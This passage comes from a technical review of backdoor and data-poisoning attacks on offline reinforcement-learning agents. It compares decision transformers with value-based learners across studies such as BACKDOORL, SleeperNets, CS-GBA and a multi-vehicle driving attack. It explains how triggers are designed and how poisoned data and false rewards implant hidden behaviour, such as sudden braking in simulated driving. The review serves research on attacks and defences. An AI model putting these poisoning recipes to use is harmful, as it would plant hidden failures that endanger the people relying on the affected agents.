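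The same cells made the backdoor unreliable. On an empty 23 × 23 grid, the backdoored agent went to the attacker's destination in every trial, although no trigger had appeared. The cells had entered their triggered range between about steps 23 and 30, after ordinary observations and actions. Yang and colleagues had not trained the agent on this grid, and most of the accidental activations they found occurred in environments unlike those used in training.

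*BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) removed the need to tamper with observations. The victim plays a two-player game, and the trigger is a move by its opponent. In four simulated contests, such as racing past the opponent to a finish line or pushing it over, the trigger was standing still, which a normal opponent seldom does but a human observer would hardly notice.

Because the memory fades, Wang and colleagues wanted the victim to lose quickly once triggered. They trained a separate agent to fail as fast as possible by rewarding low scores and penalizing every extra step. It lost in 12.2% to 51.3% fewer steps than an agent that did nothing. They then recorded games in which a scripted victim played well until the trigger appeared and deliberately failed afterwards. They trained an LSTM to imitate these recordings. The recorded states left out the script's flag for whether the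 trigger had appeared, so the LSTM had to infer this from the history. The trigger reduced the victim's winning rate by 17% to 37%.

A decision transformer could learn from the same recordings, since it too is trained by imitation. However, most of the victim's games lasted 60 to 70 steps, so the opponent's move would leave the context window of a model with $K=20$ long before the end. The attack would have to make the victim fail within 20 steps or rely on later traces of the trigger, such as the victim's own odd actions.

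*A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a sequence as the trigger. The attacker specifies a pattern over $N_t$ timesteps and a duration $L$ for the backdoor behaviour, then rewrites randomly chosen stretches of the training data to match the pattern. The attacker changes the reward only at the step that completes the pattern. Long patterns use up the poisoning budget quickly. If the attacker may alter fewer than 5% of 1,000 steps, a ten-step pattern fits at most four times, whereas a one-step trigger fits 49 times.

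The attack keeps both $N_t$ and $L$ to ten steps or fewer, because an LSTM needs more neurons and longer training to retain a longer history. A ten-step pattern with a ten-step effect would just fit in a decision transformer's 20-step window.

A transformer keeps each state exactly until it leaves the context window, whereas an LSTM's memory can fade gradually. If the LSTM's forget gate stays at 0.9, about 12% of a stored signal remains after 20 steps and 0.5% after 50, but if the gate stays at 1, the signal never fades. Wang and colleagues put the practical limit of an LSTM's memory at hundreds of steps. A backdoor in a recurrent policy can therefore last longer, but the network must learn what to store while the trigger is present. A transformer can look back at the trigger directly, which may make short patterns easier to learn.

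### Other cars' movements as the trigger

The most developed pattern triggers come from *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025), which describes an attack in simulated driving. The trigger is a manoeuvre by other cars that the attacker controls. The attack poisons 10% of the training data. The researchers imagine the attacker as an outside company hired to label driving data, with access to the whole dataset but no control over training.

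The driving policy receives its own car's speed and heading, directions to the next checkpoints and laser measurements of the distance to surrounding objects. It outputs steering and throttle. Chen, Feng and colleagues specify the trigger in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about when things happen. Let $\mu^i$ be true when car $i$ is inside a chosen region of the road, and let $\mathbf{F}_{[a,b]}$ mean "at some moment between times $a$ and $b$". A manoeuvre by two cars is then

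$$\Phi = \mathbf{F}_{[a_1,b_1]}\,\mu^1 \wedge \mathbf{F}_{[a_2,b_2]}\,\mu^2$$

which requires each car to reach its region during its own time window. The language can also require a car to stay in a region or keep out of it.

Each car follows a simple driving program for keeping its lane, overtaking or braking. Software gives the resulting movements a positive score if they satisfy the formula and a negative one if they do not. If the score is not positive, the attacker randomly changes the cars' starting positions and speeds and tries again. The attacker adds the successful runs to the dataset, replacing the victim's recorded action with the target action and altering its reward.

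Poisoning with the trigger alone made the backdoor activate too easily. An agent trained to react when two cars passed it together also reacted when only one did. The researchers therefore added an equal number of near misses, runs that scored clearly below zero and in which the victim drove correctly. For the two-car trigger, this reduced the share of near-miss episodes in which the victim failed to reach its destination from 100% to 0% on easy roads, 9% on medium roads and 11% on hard ones. The tests appear to have replayed the same starting positions and speeds that had produced the near misses, so they provide little evidence about other kinds of near miss.

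The choice of near misses also involves a trade-off. When the researchers allowed near misses that scored closer to the trigger, the two-car backdoor on easy roads caused failure in 91% of triggered episodes instead of 100%, presumably because the agent had to respond in opposite ways to very similar scenes.

They combined three manoeuvres with two target actions, a sudden left turn and sudden braking. The table gives the share of triggered episodes in which the car failed to reach its destination, on easy, medium and hard roads. The victim was trained with COptiDICE, an offline algorithm that reweights the recorded data to favour high reward:

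| Manoeuvre of the attacker's cars | Left turn | Braking |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass the victim together | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 |
| One passes, one overtakes | 1.00 / 1.00 / 0.89 | 0.85 / 0.76 / 0.70 |
| One brakes ahead, one overtakes | 0.90 / 0.73 / 0.56 | 0.81 / 0.77 / 0.53 |

At the same poisoning rate, manoeuvres that needed more coordination worked less reliably. The medium and hard road labels are uncertain, because a second comparison in the paper gives 0.89 for medium roads and 1.00 for hard ones in the second row of left turns. Clean agents failed in 0%, 23% and 18% of episodes.

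Traffic records suggest that accidental activation would be uncommon but not negligible. In a sample of 50,000 records from American roads, two cars together passed a third in 0.13% of passing events. The figures for the other two manoeuvres were 0.10% and 0.065%, but the researchers had no good way to choose a denominator for them.

### A pattern trigger in a decision transformer

One of the five agents in these experiments is a return-conditioned sequence model. Chen, Feng and colleagues first attacked behaviour cloning (BC), COptiDICE and BCQ, a value-based learner that keeps close to the recorded actions. In an additional test of learners designed for safety, they attacked BC-safe, which imitates only low-risk trajectories, and the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), a decision transformer with added regularization and data augmentation. Each cell shows how often the poisoned agent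 failed to reach its destination, first without the trigger and then with it:

| Agent | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 0.33 → 0.90 | 0.45 → 0.71 | 0.35 → 0.31 |
| BCQ | 0.00 → 0.69 | 0.28 → 0.83 | 0.37 → 0.78 |
| COptiDICE | 0.00 → 1.00 | 0.15 → 1.00 | 0.33 → 1.00 |
| BC-safe | 0.35 → 0.92 | 0.48 → 0.73 | 0.36 → 0.71 |
| CDT | 0.15 → 0.73 | 0.32 → 0.69 | 0.34 → 0.65 |

The backdoor therefore worked only partly on CDT, a decision transformer. With the trigger, CDT earned 49% of its untriggered reward on easy roads and about 65% on the others, whereas COptiDICE earned between 2% and 19%. Chen, Feng and colleagues suspect that CDT is less affected because it chooses its actions partly at random and so sometimes doesn't take the target action. They do not test this, for example by making CDT always take its most likely action.

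The experiment does not show that CDT used its context window to recognize the manoeuvre. The backdoor also worked on BC, BCQ and COptiDICE, which in their standard forms act on the current state alone. At some moment in the manoeuvre, the laser readings alone must therefore have been distinctive enough, perhaps when two cars were level with the victim, one on each side. *Plan2Cleanse* also assumes that a single state is enough, since its formal definition treats every state as either normal or triggered and the policy never needs the history.

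The researchers wanted a backdoor that fired only when the two cars passed at 60 miles per hour, but it fired at speeds from 25 to 80, and adding near-miss examples at other speeds did not help. A policy cannot tell from the distances at one instant how fast they are changing, but it could by comparing successive states.

The length of the manoeuvre is another reason for doubt. Chen, Feng and colleagues do not give the length of CDT's window, but in their traffic analysis they allow ten seconds for a manoeuvre. At ten decisions per second, a window of 20 steps would cover only two seconds.

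A trigger that depends on the context window would be a series of individually ordinary states that act as a signal only in a certain order, such as a car passing on the left and then on the right. None of these studies tests such a trigger on a decision transformer.

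## Why might sequence models and value-based learners differ under attack?

A value-based learner uses recorded rewards to rank actions, so an attacker can make a bad action look good by falsifying its reward, whereas a sequence model learns to reproduce recorded actions, so the attacker has to supply examples of the action itself. Dai and colleagues cite this as a main reason why earlier attacks do badly against sequence models. A small worked example suggests that the difference is real but narrower than they imply. It depends largely on how clearly a network separates triggered states from clean ones.

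### The two objectives

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual value-based recipe as two alternating steps. The learner fits the value function $Q$ to a target made of the recorded reward and its own estimate for the next state:

$$Q^{k+1} \leftarrow \arg\min_Q \; \mathbb{E}_{s,a,s'}\left[\left(r + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi^k}\left[Q^k(s',a')\right] - Q(s,a)\right)^2\right]$$

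A value-based learner fits $Q$ at a state $s$ to a target that combines the reward with its estimate at the next state $s'$, then moves the policy $\pi$ towards the actions with the highest $Q$. Because each estimate depends on the one after it, a false reward also changes the values of the states that lead to it.

The next action $a'$ may be one that the dataset never shows in that state. Its value is then a guess, and a policy that looks for high values will find the guesses that are too high. CQL, the method of Kumar and colleagues, adds a penalty to the fitting step:

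$$\alpha \sum_a \left(\pi(a \mid s) - \hat{\pi}_\beta(a \mid s)\right) Q(s,a)$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, $\hat{\pi}_\beta(a \mid s)$ is the frequency of that action in the dataset at the same state, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty lowers the values of actions that the policy takes more often than they appear in the dataset and raises the values of those it takes less often. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that the penalty falls mainly on unrecorded actions because the Bellman error constrains the values of recorded ones.

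A decision transformer is trained only to minimize the squared gap between predicted and recorded actions, and it never compares two actions to see which is better. Chen and colleagues conjecture that it needs no pessimism penalty because it never optimizes a learned value function and so cannot exploit its errors.

### One state, two actions

Suppose that in some state the normal action is worth 10, the attacker's target action is worth 2, and either action ends the episode. The attacker adds the trigger to this state and wants the policy to choose the target action.

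A value-based learner takes the target action only if it estimates a higher value for that action than for the normal one. Suppose it values the normal action at 10 in the clean state, and the network carries that estimate over when the trigger is present. The attacker must then show a reward above 10 for the target action in triggered examples. A reward of 9 would fail no matter how many examples the attacker added. A learner that copies actions does not compare values, so the attacker needs only enough triggered examples that contain the target action.

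The example exaggerates the attacker's difficulty, because someone who poisons a dataset usually rewrites a recorded step without carrying out the target action. The altered data then already show the target action earning the normal action's reward of 10, so the attacker has to raise that reward only a little. In longer tasks, the next state may also come from the original action, as it does in *CS-GBA* (Zhao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), an attack on offline value-based learners.

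### Adding the conservative penalty

A network may not fully separate a triggered state from its clean version. Suppose it treats the two as one state, so that it learns from a mixture of examples in which a share $q$ contains the target action and the rest contain the normal one. For a task of one step, with a separate value for each action, CQL's objective is smallest when

$$Q(a) = r(a) - \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{\hat{\pi}_\beta(a)} - 1\right)$$

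Let $R$ be the reward that the poisoned examples attach to the target action, and $p$ the probability that the policy takes it. The policy stops changing when both actions have the same value, which happens at

$$p = q + \frac{q(1-q)(R-10)}{\alpha}$$

where a result below 0 means never and one above 1 means always. This calculation is an illustration and does not come from the paper. The first term is the probability that a learner trained to copy discrete actions would give the target action. The second is the influence of the reward, and it shrinks as the penalty grows. With $\alpha = 1$:

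| Share of examples with the target action | Copying learner | CQL, $R=2$ | CQL, $R=10$ | CQL, $R=12$ | CQL, $R=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the original reward of 10, the conservative learner behaves the same as the copying learner. A large false reward can make up for having few poisoned examples against the conservative learner, but not against the copying learner. A strong penalty removes much of this advantage. *Exclusively Penalized Q-learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same tendency in general terms: as $\alpha$ rises, the policy tends to stay closer to the actions in the data.

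In the last row, triggered states occur only in poisoned data, and the network separates them completely from clean ones. The conservative learner therefore sees only the target action in triggered states. The penalty keeps lowering the value of the normal action, with no Bellman error to counteract it, so even a true reward of 2 is enough for the attack to succeed.

Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough $\alpha$, their penalty stops the learner from overestimating its policy's value. The proof offers little protection here because it assumes that every action occurs in the data at every recorded state and that the data come from the real task. The triggered states don't meet the first condition, and poisoned data don't meet the second.

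The difference between the two kinds of learner therefore depends on how far each network generalizes from clean states to triggered ones. None of these studies has measured this generalization for both kinds.

### Rewards that ignore the future

In a longer task, the value of an action includes the rewards that come after it, so a fixed false reward may be too small or may have side effects. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) prove this in *SleeperNets* for online learning, where the agent gathers its own experience and the attacker can alter it during training. The attacks they consider give the agent a reward of $c$ for taking the target action in a triggered state and $-c$ for any other action there. For every $c$ and every poisoning rate, they construct tasks on which the attack fails.

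In one task, the target action earns $c$ at the start and nothing afterwards. The other action costs $c$ but leads to a state that pays $c$ at every later step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the other action is worth about $-c + 99c = 98c$, so the agent avoids the target action. A larger $c$ does not help because both sides grow together. (Rathbun and colleagues say that this happens when the discount factor exceeds 1/2. Discounting the first later payment as well makes it 2/3.)

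In another task, the backdoor is noticeable because it changes the agent's behavior even without the trigger. The agent can reach the finish by a fast or a slow route, and the slow one passes through more states in which it might receive the attacker's bonus. If $\beta$ is the share of poisoned states and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the slow route has the higher expected return whenever $\gamma > 1 - \beta$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, poisoning slightly more than 1% of states is enough to make the agent choose the slow route.

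These proofs show that fixed-reward attacks can fail, but not that they usually do. In experiments by Rathbun and colleagues, a fixed-reward attack still produced the target action at least 98% of the time in the Atari games Breakout and Qbert.

Their alternative adapts the false reward to the agent's current value function $V$. In a triggered state, the reward becomes

$$r' = \mathbf{1}[a = a^\dagger] - \gamma V(s')$$

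Subtracting the discounted value of the next state from the reward cancels that value in the action's total. Suppose neither action earns an immediate reward, but the normal action leads to a state worth 10 after discounting and the target action leads to one worth 2. If the attacker adds a reward of 1 for the target action, the normal action now totals $0 - 10 + 10 = 0$ and the target action totals $1 - 2 + 2 = 1$. The target action has the higher total whatever the original numbers were. A second correction, to the reward just before the triggered state, keeps the values of clean states unchanged.

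Rathbun and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for the altered task always takes the target action in triggered states and is also optimal for the original task in clean states. The proof requires that the trigger never occurs in ordinary states, that each triggered state corresponds to exactly one clean state, and that the attacker knows $V$ exactly. The result applies to a trained agent only if the learner reaches an optimal policy.

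In practice, SleeperNets estimates $V$ from the rewards of the episode that has just ended. Against agents trained with PPO on six tasks, it produced the target action every time and kept at least 96.5% of the clean return. TrojDRL without control of the agent's actions, a fixed-reward attack, produced the target action between 57.2% and 99.8% of the time. The comparison somewhat favours SleeperNets, because Rathbun and colleagues report the best of six settings for it and the best of two for each rival. All the tasks had a finite set of actions.

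Cancelling the future value was necessary in some of these tasks but not in others. On a car-racing task, the attack succeeded at most 23.2% of the time without the subtraction at the triggered step and at least 97.1% of the time with it. On Breakout, the attack always succeeded with or without the subtraction.

Rathbun and colleagues leave tests on offline learners to future work. An attacker who can only edit a dataset acts before training begins, so there is no current policy whose value they could cancel. Instead, they could use the returns recorded in the dataset or train their own value network.

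The same edits would probably backfire on a decision transformer. Without discounting, an episode with rewards 1, 1 and 1 has returns-to-go of 3, 2 and 1. Poisoning the middle step changes its reward to $1 - 1 = 0$ and the first reward to $1 - 1 + 2 = 2$, so the returns-to-go become 3, 1 and 1. The target action is always paired with a return-to-go of 1, however good the episode was. On a task with returns in the thousands, a model that follows its return-to-go would associate the target action with a return that no user requests. The proof behind this recipe applies to learners that maximize reward, and nobody has tested the recipe on a sequence model.

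### Why sequence models might be harder to backdoor

By definition, reward edits do not act directly on a return-conditioned sequence model's loss, but this matters only if they strongly affect value-based learners. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found that on many benchmark datasets, offline learners produced good policies even when every reward was zero or had its sign reversed. They attribute this to pessimism, which keeps the agent close to the data, combined with data that already show mostly sensible behaviour, and they prove conditions under which it must happen. An attacker who falsifies rewards may therefore have less influence over a pessimistic value-based learner than the Bellman update suggests.

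Chen and colleagues moved all of each episode's reward to its last step. On Hopper with medium-expert data, CQL's score fell from 111.0 to 9.0, while the decision transformer's stayed at about 107. This shows that a decision transformer tolerates changes in when rewards arrive, but the test did not cover false totals, because the sum of each episode's rewards stayed the same.

Rewards can also affect a decision transformer indirectly, through the return-to-go. Suppose 10% of the examples are poisoned with the target action, and the attacker edits rewards so that 90% of these have the high return-to-go that users request, compared with 10% of the clean examples. The poisoned share of examples with that return-to-go is then $0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09)$, or 50%. If a model used its return-to-go as a filter, its effective poisoning rate would be five times the dataset's. The reward-editing test by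 Dai and colleagues found no such effect, but its target action was so easy to learn that the test could not have shown much of one.

An attacker can backdoor a reward-maximizing learner without editing its rewards. *UBA-ORL* lists one such attack, an online method called Daze that works through the simulator.

**The context in training differs from the context at run time.** This mismatch barely mattered for the original decision transformer when Dai and colleagues put the trigger on every state of a segment, and an attacker can avoid most of it by poisoning isolated steps. It is therefore more a weakness of certain attacks than a defence of the model.

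The context may help the model in another way, because it includes 19 clean states alongside the triggered one. *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* (2023) reports that a decision transformer had an advantage when observations were corrupted, and attributes this to the model's use of history. Even so, the decision transformer performed significantly worse than RIQL, a version of the value-based learner IQL designed to withstand corrupted data. These tests used corrupted data without triggers, so they only suggest how the models might respond to a backdoor.

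The abstract of *TrojanTO* gives "large network size" as one reason earlier attacks failed, but Dai and colleagues report no experiment that varies it. Their decision transformers have three layers of 128 or 256 units, or roughly 0.6 or 2.4 million weights by the usual count. A larger network could just as well help an attacker, since it has more room to learn a backdoor without changing its ordinary behaviour.

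The high cost of retraining a large model is a separate issue of access, and the victim bears that cost when an attacker poisons the dataset.

**Continuous actions are hard to control exactly.** Dai and colleagues list this among the obstacles, and their results for targets inside the action range support it. But this difficulty doesn't explain a difference between sequence models and value-based learners, because value-based learners control the same simulated robots with the same continuous actions. It matters more for distinguishing attacks that require one exact action from those that only need the agent to perform badly.

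### Why sequence models might be easier to backdoor

Researchers first demonstrated backdoors in supervised learning. According to *TrojanWorld* (2026), early work concentrated on classifiers and generative models, and later work extended it to agents that make sequences of decisions. Training a decision transformer resembles supervised learning, because the attacker supplies an input and the output that should go with it. Baffle succeeded against behaviour cloning, which also copies actions, so the same method can carry over to policies trained this way.

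Decision transformers most resemble classifiers when their actions are discrete, a case that Dai and colleagues did not test. With continuous actions, the model may output an action between the poisoned and clean ones instead of the attacker's target.

**Sequence models have no value estimate to rule out a bad action.** In the worked example, with a reward of 2 and the target action in half of the examples, CQL rejected that action, while the copying learner took it half the time. Zhao and colleagues argue that conservative learners generally suppress unusual triggers and unusual actions, and they designed *CS-GBA* to get around this. It changes the recorded action in a few small steps that lower its estimated value, which makes the action harmful but keeps it close to the data. It then attaches a high reward. The trigger sets one state component to its 95th percentile, a high but ordinary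 value, and leaves related components unchanged.

Their account of the obstacle is only partly right for CQL. The penalty compares actions within a state, and Kumar and colleagues point out that training never queries $Q$ on states outside the dataset, so an unusual trigger incurs no penalty by itself. It may even help the attacker, because a network can more easily tell triggered states from clean ones. An unusual action is at a disadvantage only to the extent that the network generalizes to triggered states from clean ones, where the action is absent.

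A decision transformer conditions on return-to-go, which is a weak substitute for a value estimate. If an attacker carried out the harmful action and recorded the result, the return-to-go would be low, and requesting a high return would steer the model away from that action. An attacker can avoid this by changing only the recorded action, which leaves the high return from the original, successful behaviour in place.

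Dai and colleagues expect organizations to rely increasingly on large pretrained sequence models, which would give attackers more chances to tamper with them. This forecast is about how people will distribute models, not how the models learn. Their example is a policy downloaded from the CleanRL library. Rathbun and colleagues used CleanRL's version of PPO for their reward-maximizing agents, and the weight-editing attack of Vyas and colleagues also targeted PPO agents.

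The difference between the objectives matters little once training has ended. Value-based learners such as TD3+BC and IQL produce a separate policy network that acts without using the value function. An attacker who can change that network's weights can fine-tune it to imitate the target action without using rewards or value estimates, as TrojanTO does with a decision transformer.

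## Which kind of learner has proved easier to backdoor in experiments?

Neither kind of learner has clearly proved easier to backdoor in published experiments. Chen, Feng and colleagues tested the same attack on both kinds in driving tasks, and a variant of the decision transformer resisted it better than two learners that use rewards to choose among actions. Most other studies attack only one kind of learner, and they differ in what the attacker may change, what the attacker wants and how the researchers define success.

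### Nine learners trained on poisoned data

The widest set of measurements comes from the original Baffle experiments, in which Gong and colleagues trained nine offline learners on datasets with 10% of the steps poisoned. None is a sequence model, and all except behaviour cloning estimate the value of actions.

Gong and colleagues measure damage on a scale that runs from the agent's ordinary return down to the return of the deliberately weak agent that supplied the bad actions:

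$$\text{fall} = \frac{R_{\text{ordinary}} - R_{\text{triggered}}}{R_{\text{ordinary}} - R_{\text{weak}}}$$

On Hopper, for example, behaviour cloning earned 3,544 without the trigger and 699 with it, and the weak agent earned 252. The fall is therefore 2,845 out of 3,292, or 86%. The table gives the fall in percent when the trigger appeared for 20 consecutive steps, worked out from the published returns:

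| Learner | How it chooses actions | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Driving | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLAS-P | searches a learned space of plausible actions | 83 | 40 | 74 | 64 | 65 |
| AWAC | copies recorded actions, giving more weight to valuable ones | 66 | 67 | 71 | 49 | 63 |
| TD3+BC | seeks high value but stays near the recorded action | 86 | 53 | 77 | 35 | 63 |
| Behaviour cloning | copies recorded actions | 86 | 41 | 76 | 36 | 60 |
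| BCQ | takes the best of several actions that resemble recorded ones | 58 | 52 | 62 | 54 | 57 |
| BEAR | keeps its policy within the range of recorded actions | 62 | 52 | 50 | 53 | 54 |
| IQL | estimates values from recorded actions only | 82 | 59 | 61 | 7 | 52 |
| CQL | lowers the values of unrecorded actions | 40 | 59 | 55 | 36 | 47 |
| SAC-off | adapts an online algorithm to recorded data | 0 | 34 | 48 | 94 | 44 |

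Gong and colleagues print quite different percentages for two of these figures, 79% for BEAR on HalfCheetah and 48% for CQL on Hopper. Their printed averages by task are 63.2% for Hopper, 53.9% for HalfCheetah, 64.7% for Walker2d and 47.4% for driving.

SAC-off has the lowest average only because it already performed poorly. On HalfCheetah its ordinary return was −300, close to the weak agent's −374. In the driving task its 94% fall was from −16 to −135, while the best clean agent earned 440. Among the other algorithms, CQL was the least affected.

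Of the nine learners tested, behaviour cloning is the most closely related to a decision transformer. Gong and colleagues describe it as more vulnerable than the others, but three learners that estimate values lost more performance on average. In these tests, behaviour cloning, which ignores rewards, was about as easy to backdoor as the learners that use them.

The poisoning, rather than the trigger alone, caused most of this damage. When the trigger appeared every 20 steps, clean agents lost 3.3% of their return and poisoned agents lost 27.4%. The damage also depended on how long the trigger stayed on. On Walker2d, CQL's return was 3,507 without the trigger, 3,516 with five triggered steps, and 1,656 with twenty.

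### Smaller budgets and hidden poison

Zhao and colleagues attacked CQL, IQL and BCQ with CS-GBA, which poisons 5% of the steps instead of 10%. Much of its advantage comes from choosing which steps to poison. The attacker trains a value function on the clean data and computes the size of its error at each step:

$$\delta = \left| r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \right|$$

A large $\delta$ means that the step would change the value estimates a lot, so the attacker poisons the 5% of steps with the largest $\delta$. Against CQL on Walker2d, with the trigger appearing every ten steps, this cut the return to 452, compared with 2,972 when a random 5% of steps were poisoned.

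The comparison with Baffle uses the same trigger schedule. Each cell gives the return without the trigger, then with it:

| Task | Learner | Baffle, 10% of steps | CS-GBA, 5% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | CQL | 3,402 → 1,336 | 3,430 → 452 |
| Walker2d | IQL | 1,227 → 511 | 1,429 → 141 |
| Walker2d | BCQ | 2,052 → 1,081 | 2,035 → 372 |
| HalfCheetah | CQL | 4,695 → 2,944 | 4,726 → 2,873 |
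| HalfCheetah | IQL | 4,641 → 3,367 | 4,672 → 2,395 |
| HalfCheetah | BCQ | 4,591 → 3,569 | 4,607 → 3,288 |
| Hopper | CQL | 951 → 29 | 1,941 → 33 |
| Hopper | IQL | 1,006 → 37 | 1,057 → 35 |
| Hopper | BCQ | 2,157 → 2,043 | 2,174 → 1,139 |

These results depend heavily on the trigger schedule. When the trigger appeared every 20 steps instead of every ten, the CQL agent on Walker2d still earned 3,166, compared with its usual 3,430.

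Gong and colleagues also found a different order of learners. In their tests, BCQ lost more of its return than CQL and IQL, but here it lost the smallest share in every task under both attacks. Even the same attack on the same learner can have very different effects. With a trigger every ten steps, Baffle cut BCQ's return on Hopper from 3,331 to 1,486 in the original study, but only from 2,157 to 2,043 in the later one. One difference between the studies is that the original mixed expert episodes into the Hopper data.

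Choosing steps by $\delta$ would probably help less against a decision transformer, which has no value estimates for those steps to change.

The attack in *UBA-ORL* poisons the data with two kinds of episode that share one trigger. One kind pairs the trigger with harmful actions, and the other pairs it with the original good actions. Both carry equally high rewards, so they offset each other during training and the trigger has little effect. The attacker later asks the developer to delete the good episodes, as a person might ask a company to delete their data, so that the trigger then leads to harmful actions.

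The researchers attacked TD3+BC, BCQ and IQL on Hopper and Walker2d. Ten consecutive triggered steps lowered the return by 10% on average before the deletion and by about 33% after it. The fall after deletion was 25% to 26% for TD3+BC, 32% to 39% for IQL and 33% to 45% for BCQ. TD3+BC was the most resistant of the three, although Baffle damaged it the most. This ranking is not fair either, because the researchers chose a different mixture of poison for each combination of task and learner.

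As a control, the researchers deleted an equal number of clean episodes instead of the good triggered ones, and the trigger did far less damage. For TD3+BC on Hopper, the trigger reduced return by 934 points when they deleted the good triggered episodes and by 244 when they deleted clean ones.

### Why the scores do not form a ranking

The next table sets these attacks beside the ones on sequence models:

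| Study | Victims | Attacker's access | Budget | Goal | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | nine offline learners, no sequence model | dataset | 10% of steps | low return | return falls by 47% to 65%, depending on the task, with 20 triggered steps |
| Zhao and colleagues | CQL, IQL, BCQ | dataset | 5% of steps | low return | return falls by 29% to 98% with a trigger every ten steps |
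| *UBA-ORL* | TD3+BC, BCQ, IQL | dataset, then a deletion request | up to 10% of episodes, 15% in one case | low return | return falls by 25% to 45% with ten triggered steps |
| Chen, Feng and colleagues | two imitation learners, BCQ, COptiDICE, Constrained Decision Transformer | dataset | 10% of the data | a sudden turn or braking | 31% to 100% of triggered episodes fail |
| Dai and colleagues, adapted Baffle | three sequence models | dataset | 10% of trajectories | one exact action | CP of 0.342 |
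| Dai and colleagues, TrojanTO | three sequence models | finished weights | ten trajectories | one exact action | ASR of 0.719, CP of 0.701 |

Lowering a policy's return and forcing an exact action are different goals. Suppose the clean action is 0.2, the target is 1, and a poisoned policy outputs 0.7 when the trigger appears. The exact-action test counts this as a failure, although such a large deviation might well topple a robot. Forcing the exact action can also do little harm. In TrojanTO, for example, five triggered steps reduced the attacked policies' return by only about 12%.

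Dai and colleagues found that twenty consecutive triggered steps cut the return of policies poisoned with the adapted Baffle attack by about 36%. As a rough comparison, the original Baffle cut returns by 47% to 65% on other learners. But the adapted version no longer selects the most damaging action in each state, so the smaller drop may reflect a weaker attack rather than more resistant policies.

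TrojanTO's success rates don't help much with the comparison either, because TrojanTO modifies the trained model, and none of the attacks on CQL, IQL and their relatives in the table could do that. A fair test would have to fine-tune the policy network of a value-based learner in the same way. Vyas and colleagues came closest by editing the weights of PPO agents, but those agents learned online and chose from a few discrete actions.

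### One attack on both kinds of learner

The driving experiment of Chen, Feng and colleagues avoids most of these problems, because all five agents faced the same attack, with the same budget and the same measure of failure. Their clean driving differed a good deal, however. The Constrained Decision Transformer, for example, failed in 15% of untriggered episodes on easy roads, and BCQ failed in none. A fairer comparison asks what share of the episodes that would otherwise succeed the trigger turned into failures. If the failure rate rises from $f_0$ to $f_1$, that share is

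$$\frac{f_1 - f_0}{1 - f_0}$$

assuming that the trigger never rescues an episode that would have failed. For the Constrained Decision Transformer on easy roads, it is $(0.73 - 0.15)/(1 - 0.15) = 0.68$. The same calculation for all five agents gives:

| Agent | How it uses rewards | Easy roads | Medium roads | Hard roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COptiDICE | gives more weight to high-reward data | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
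| BCQ | prefers actions with high estimated value | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Constrained Decision Transformer | receives the requested return as input | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| BC-safe | not at all; copies low-risk episodes | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Behaviour cloning | not at all; copies every episode | 0.85 | 0.47 | −0.06 |

The two learners that use rewards to favour some actions over others did worse on medium and hard roads than the three that mainly copy. This pattern did not hold on easy roads, where both plain imitation learners did worse than BCQ.

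This result fits the idea that altered rewards help an attacker more against learners that seek high reward, since the poisoned driving data carried altered rewards. The support is weak, though, because the Constrained Decision Transformer chooses actions partly at random, and Chen, Feng and colleagues suspect this weakened the backdoor. If so, the result is little evidence about an ordinary decision transformer, which always outputs its predicted action.

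### Corrupted data without a trigger

There is more evidence on the related question of how well the two kinds of learner cope with errors in their training data. *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared an ordinary decision transformer with several other learners on nine tasks, corrupting 30% of the recorded states, actions or rewards in each run.

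The random version adds noise of up to one standard deviation to each component of a state or action, and replaces rewards with random numbers between −30 and 30. The adversarial version uses a value function trained on clean data to shift states or actions in the direction that lowers their estimated value, and reverses the sign of the rewards.

The datasets were deliberately small, with 20 trajectories for HalfCheetah and 50 for each simulated-hand task. The table gives average scores, normalized so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. RIQL is the version of IQL built to withstand corrupted data.

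| Corruption | Behaviour cloning | CQL | RIQL | Decision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, states | 27.2 | 2.8 | 25.4 | 46.0 |
| Random, actions | 26.6 | 4.7 | 28.0 | 38.5 |
| Random, rewards | 38.9 | 3.8 | 34.7 | 50.9 |
| Adversarial, states | 31.2 | 2.1 | 32.0 | 48.4 |
| Adversarial, actions | 6.3 | 2.7 | 19.2 | 22.1 |
| Adversarial, rewards | 38.9 | 4.3 | 39.2 | 54.7 |

The decision transformer had the best average of the four in every row. Xu and colleagues attribute this to its use of sequences and its supervised training.

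CQL's scores near zero probably have more to do with the small datasets than with the corruption. On the three hand tasks, it scored between −0.3 and 0.2 whichever part of the data the researchers randomly corrupted. Behaviour cloning never uses rewards, so its score of 38.9 under reward corruption is in effect its score on clean data and a rough reference for CQL. CQL scored far below that even when the states and actions were intact. It did better where a small dataset was enough for it. On HalfCheetah with randomly corrupted rewards, CQL scored 30.4 and the decision transformer scored 9.3.

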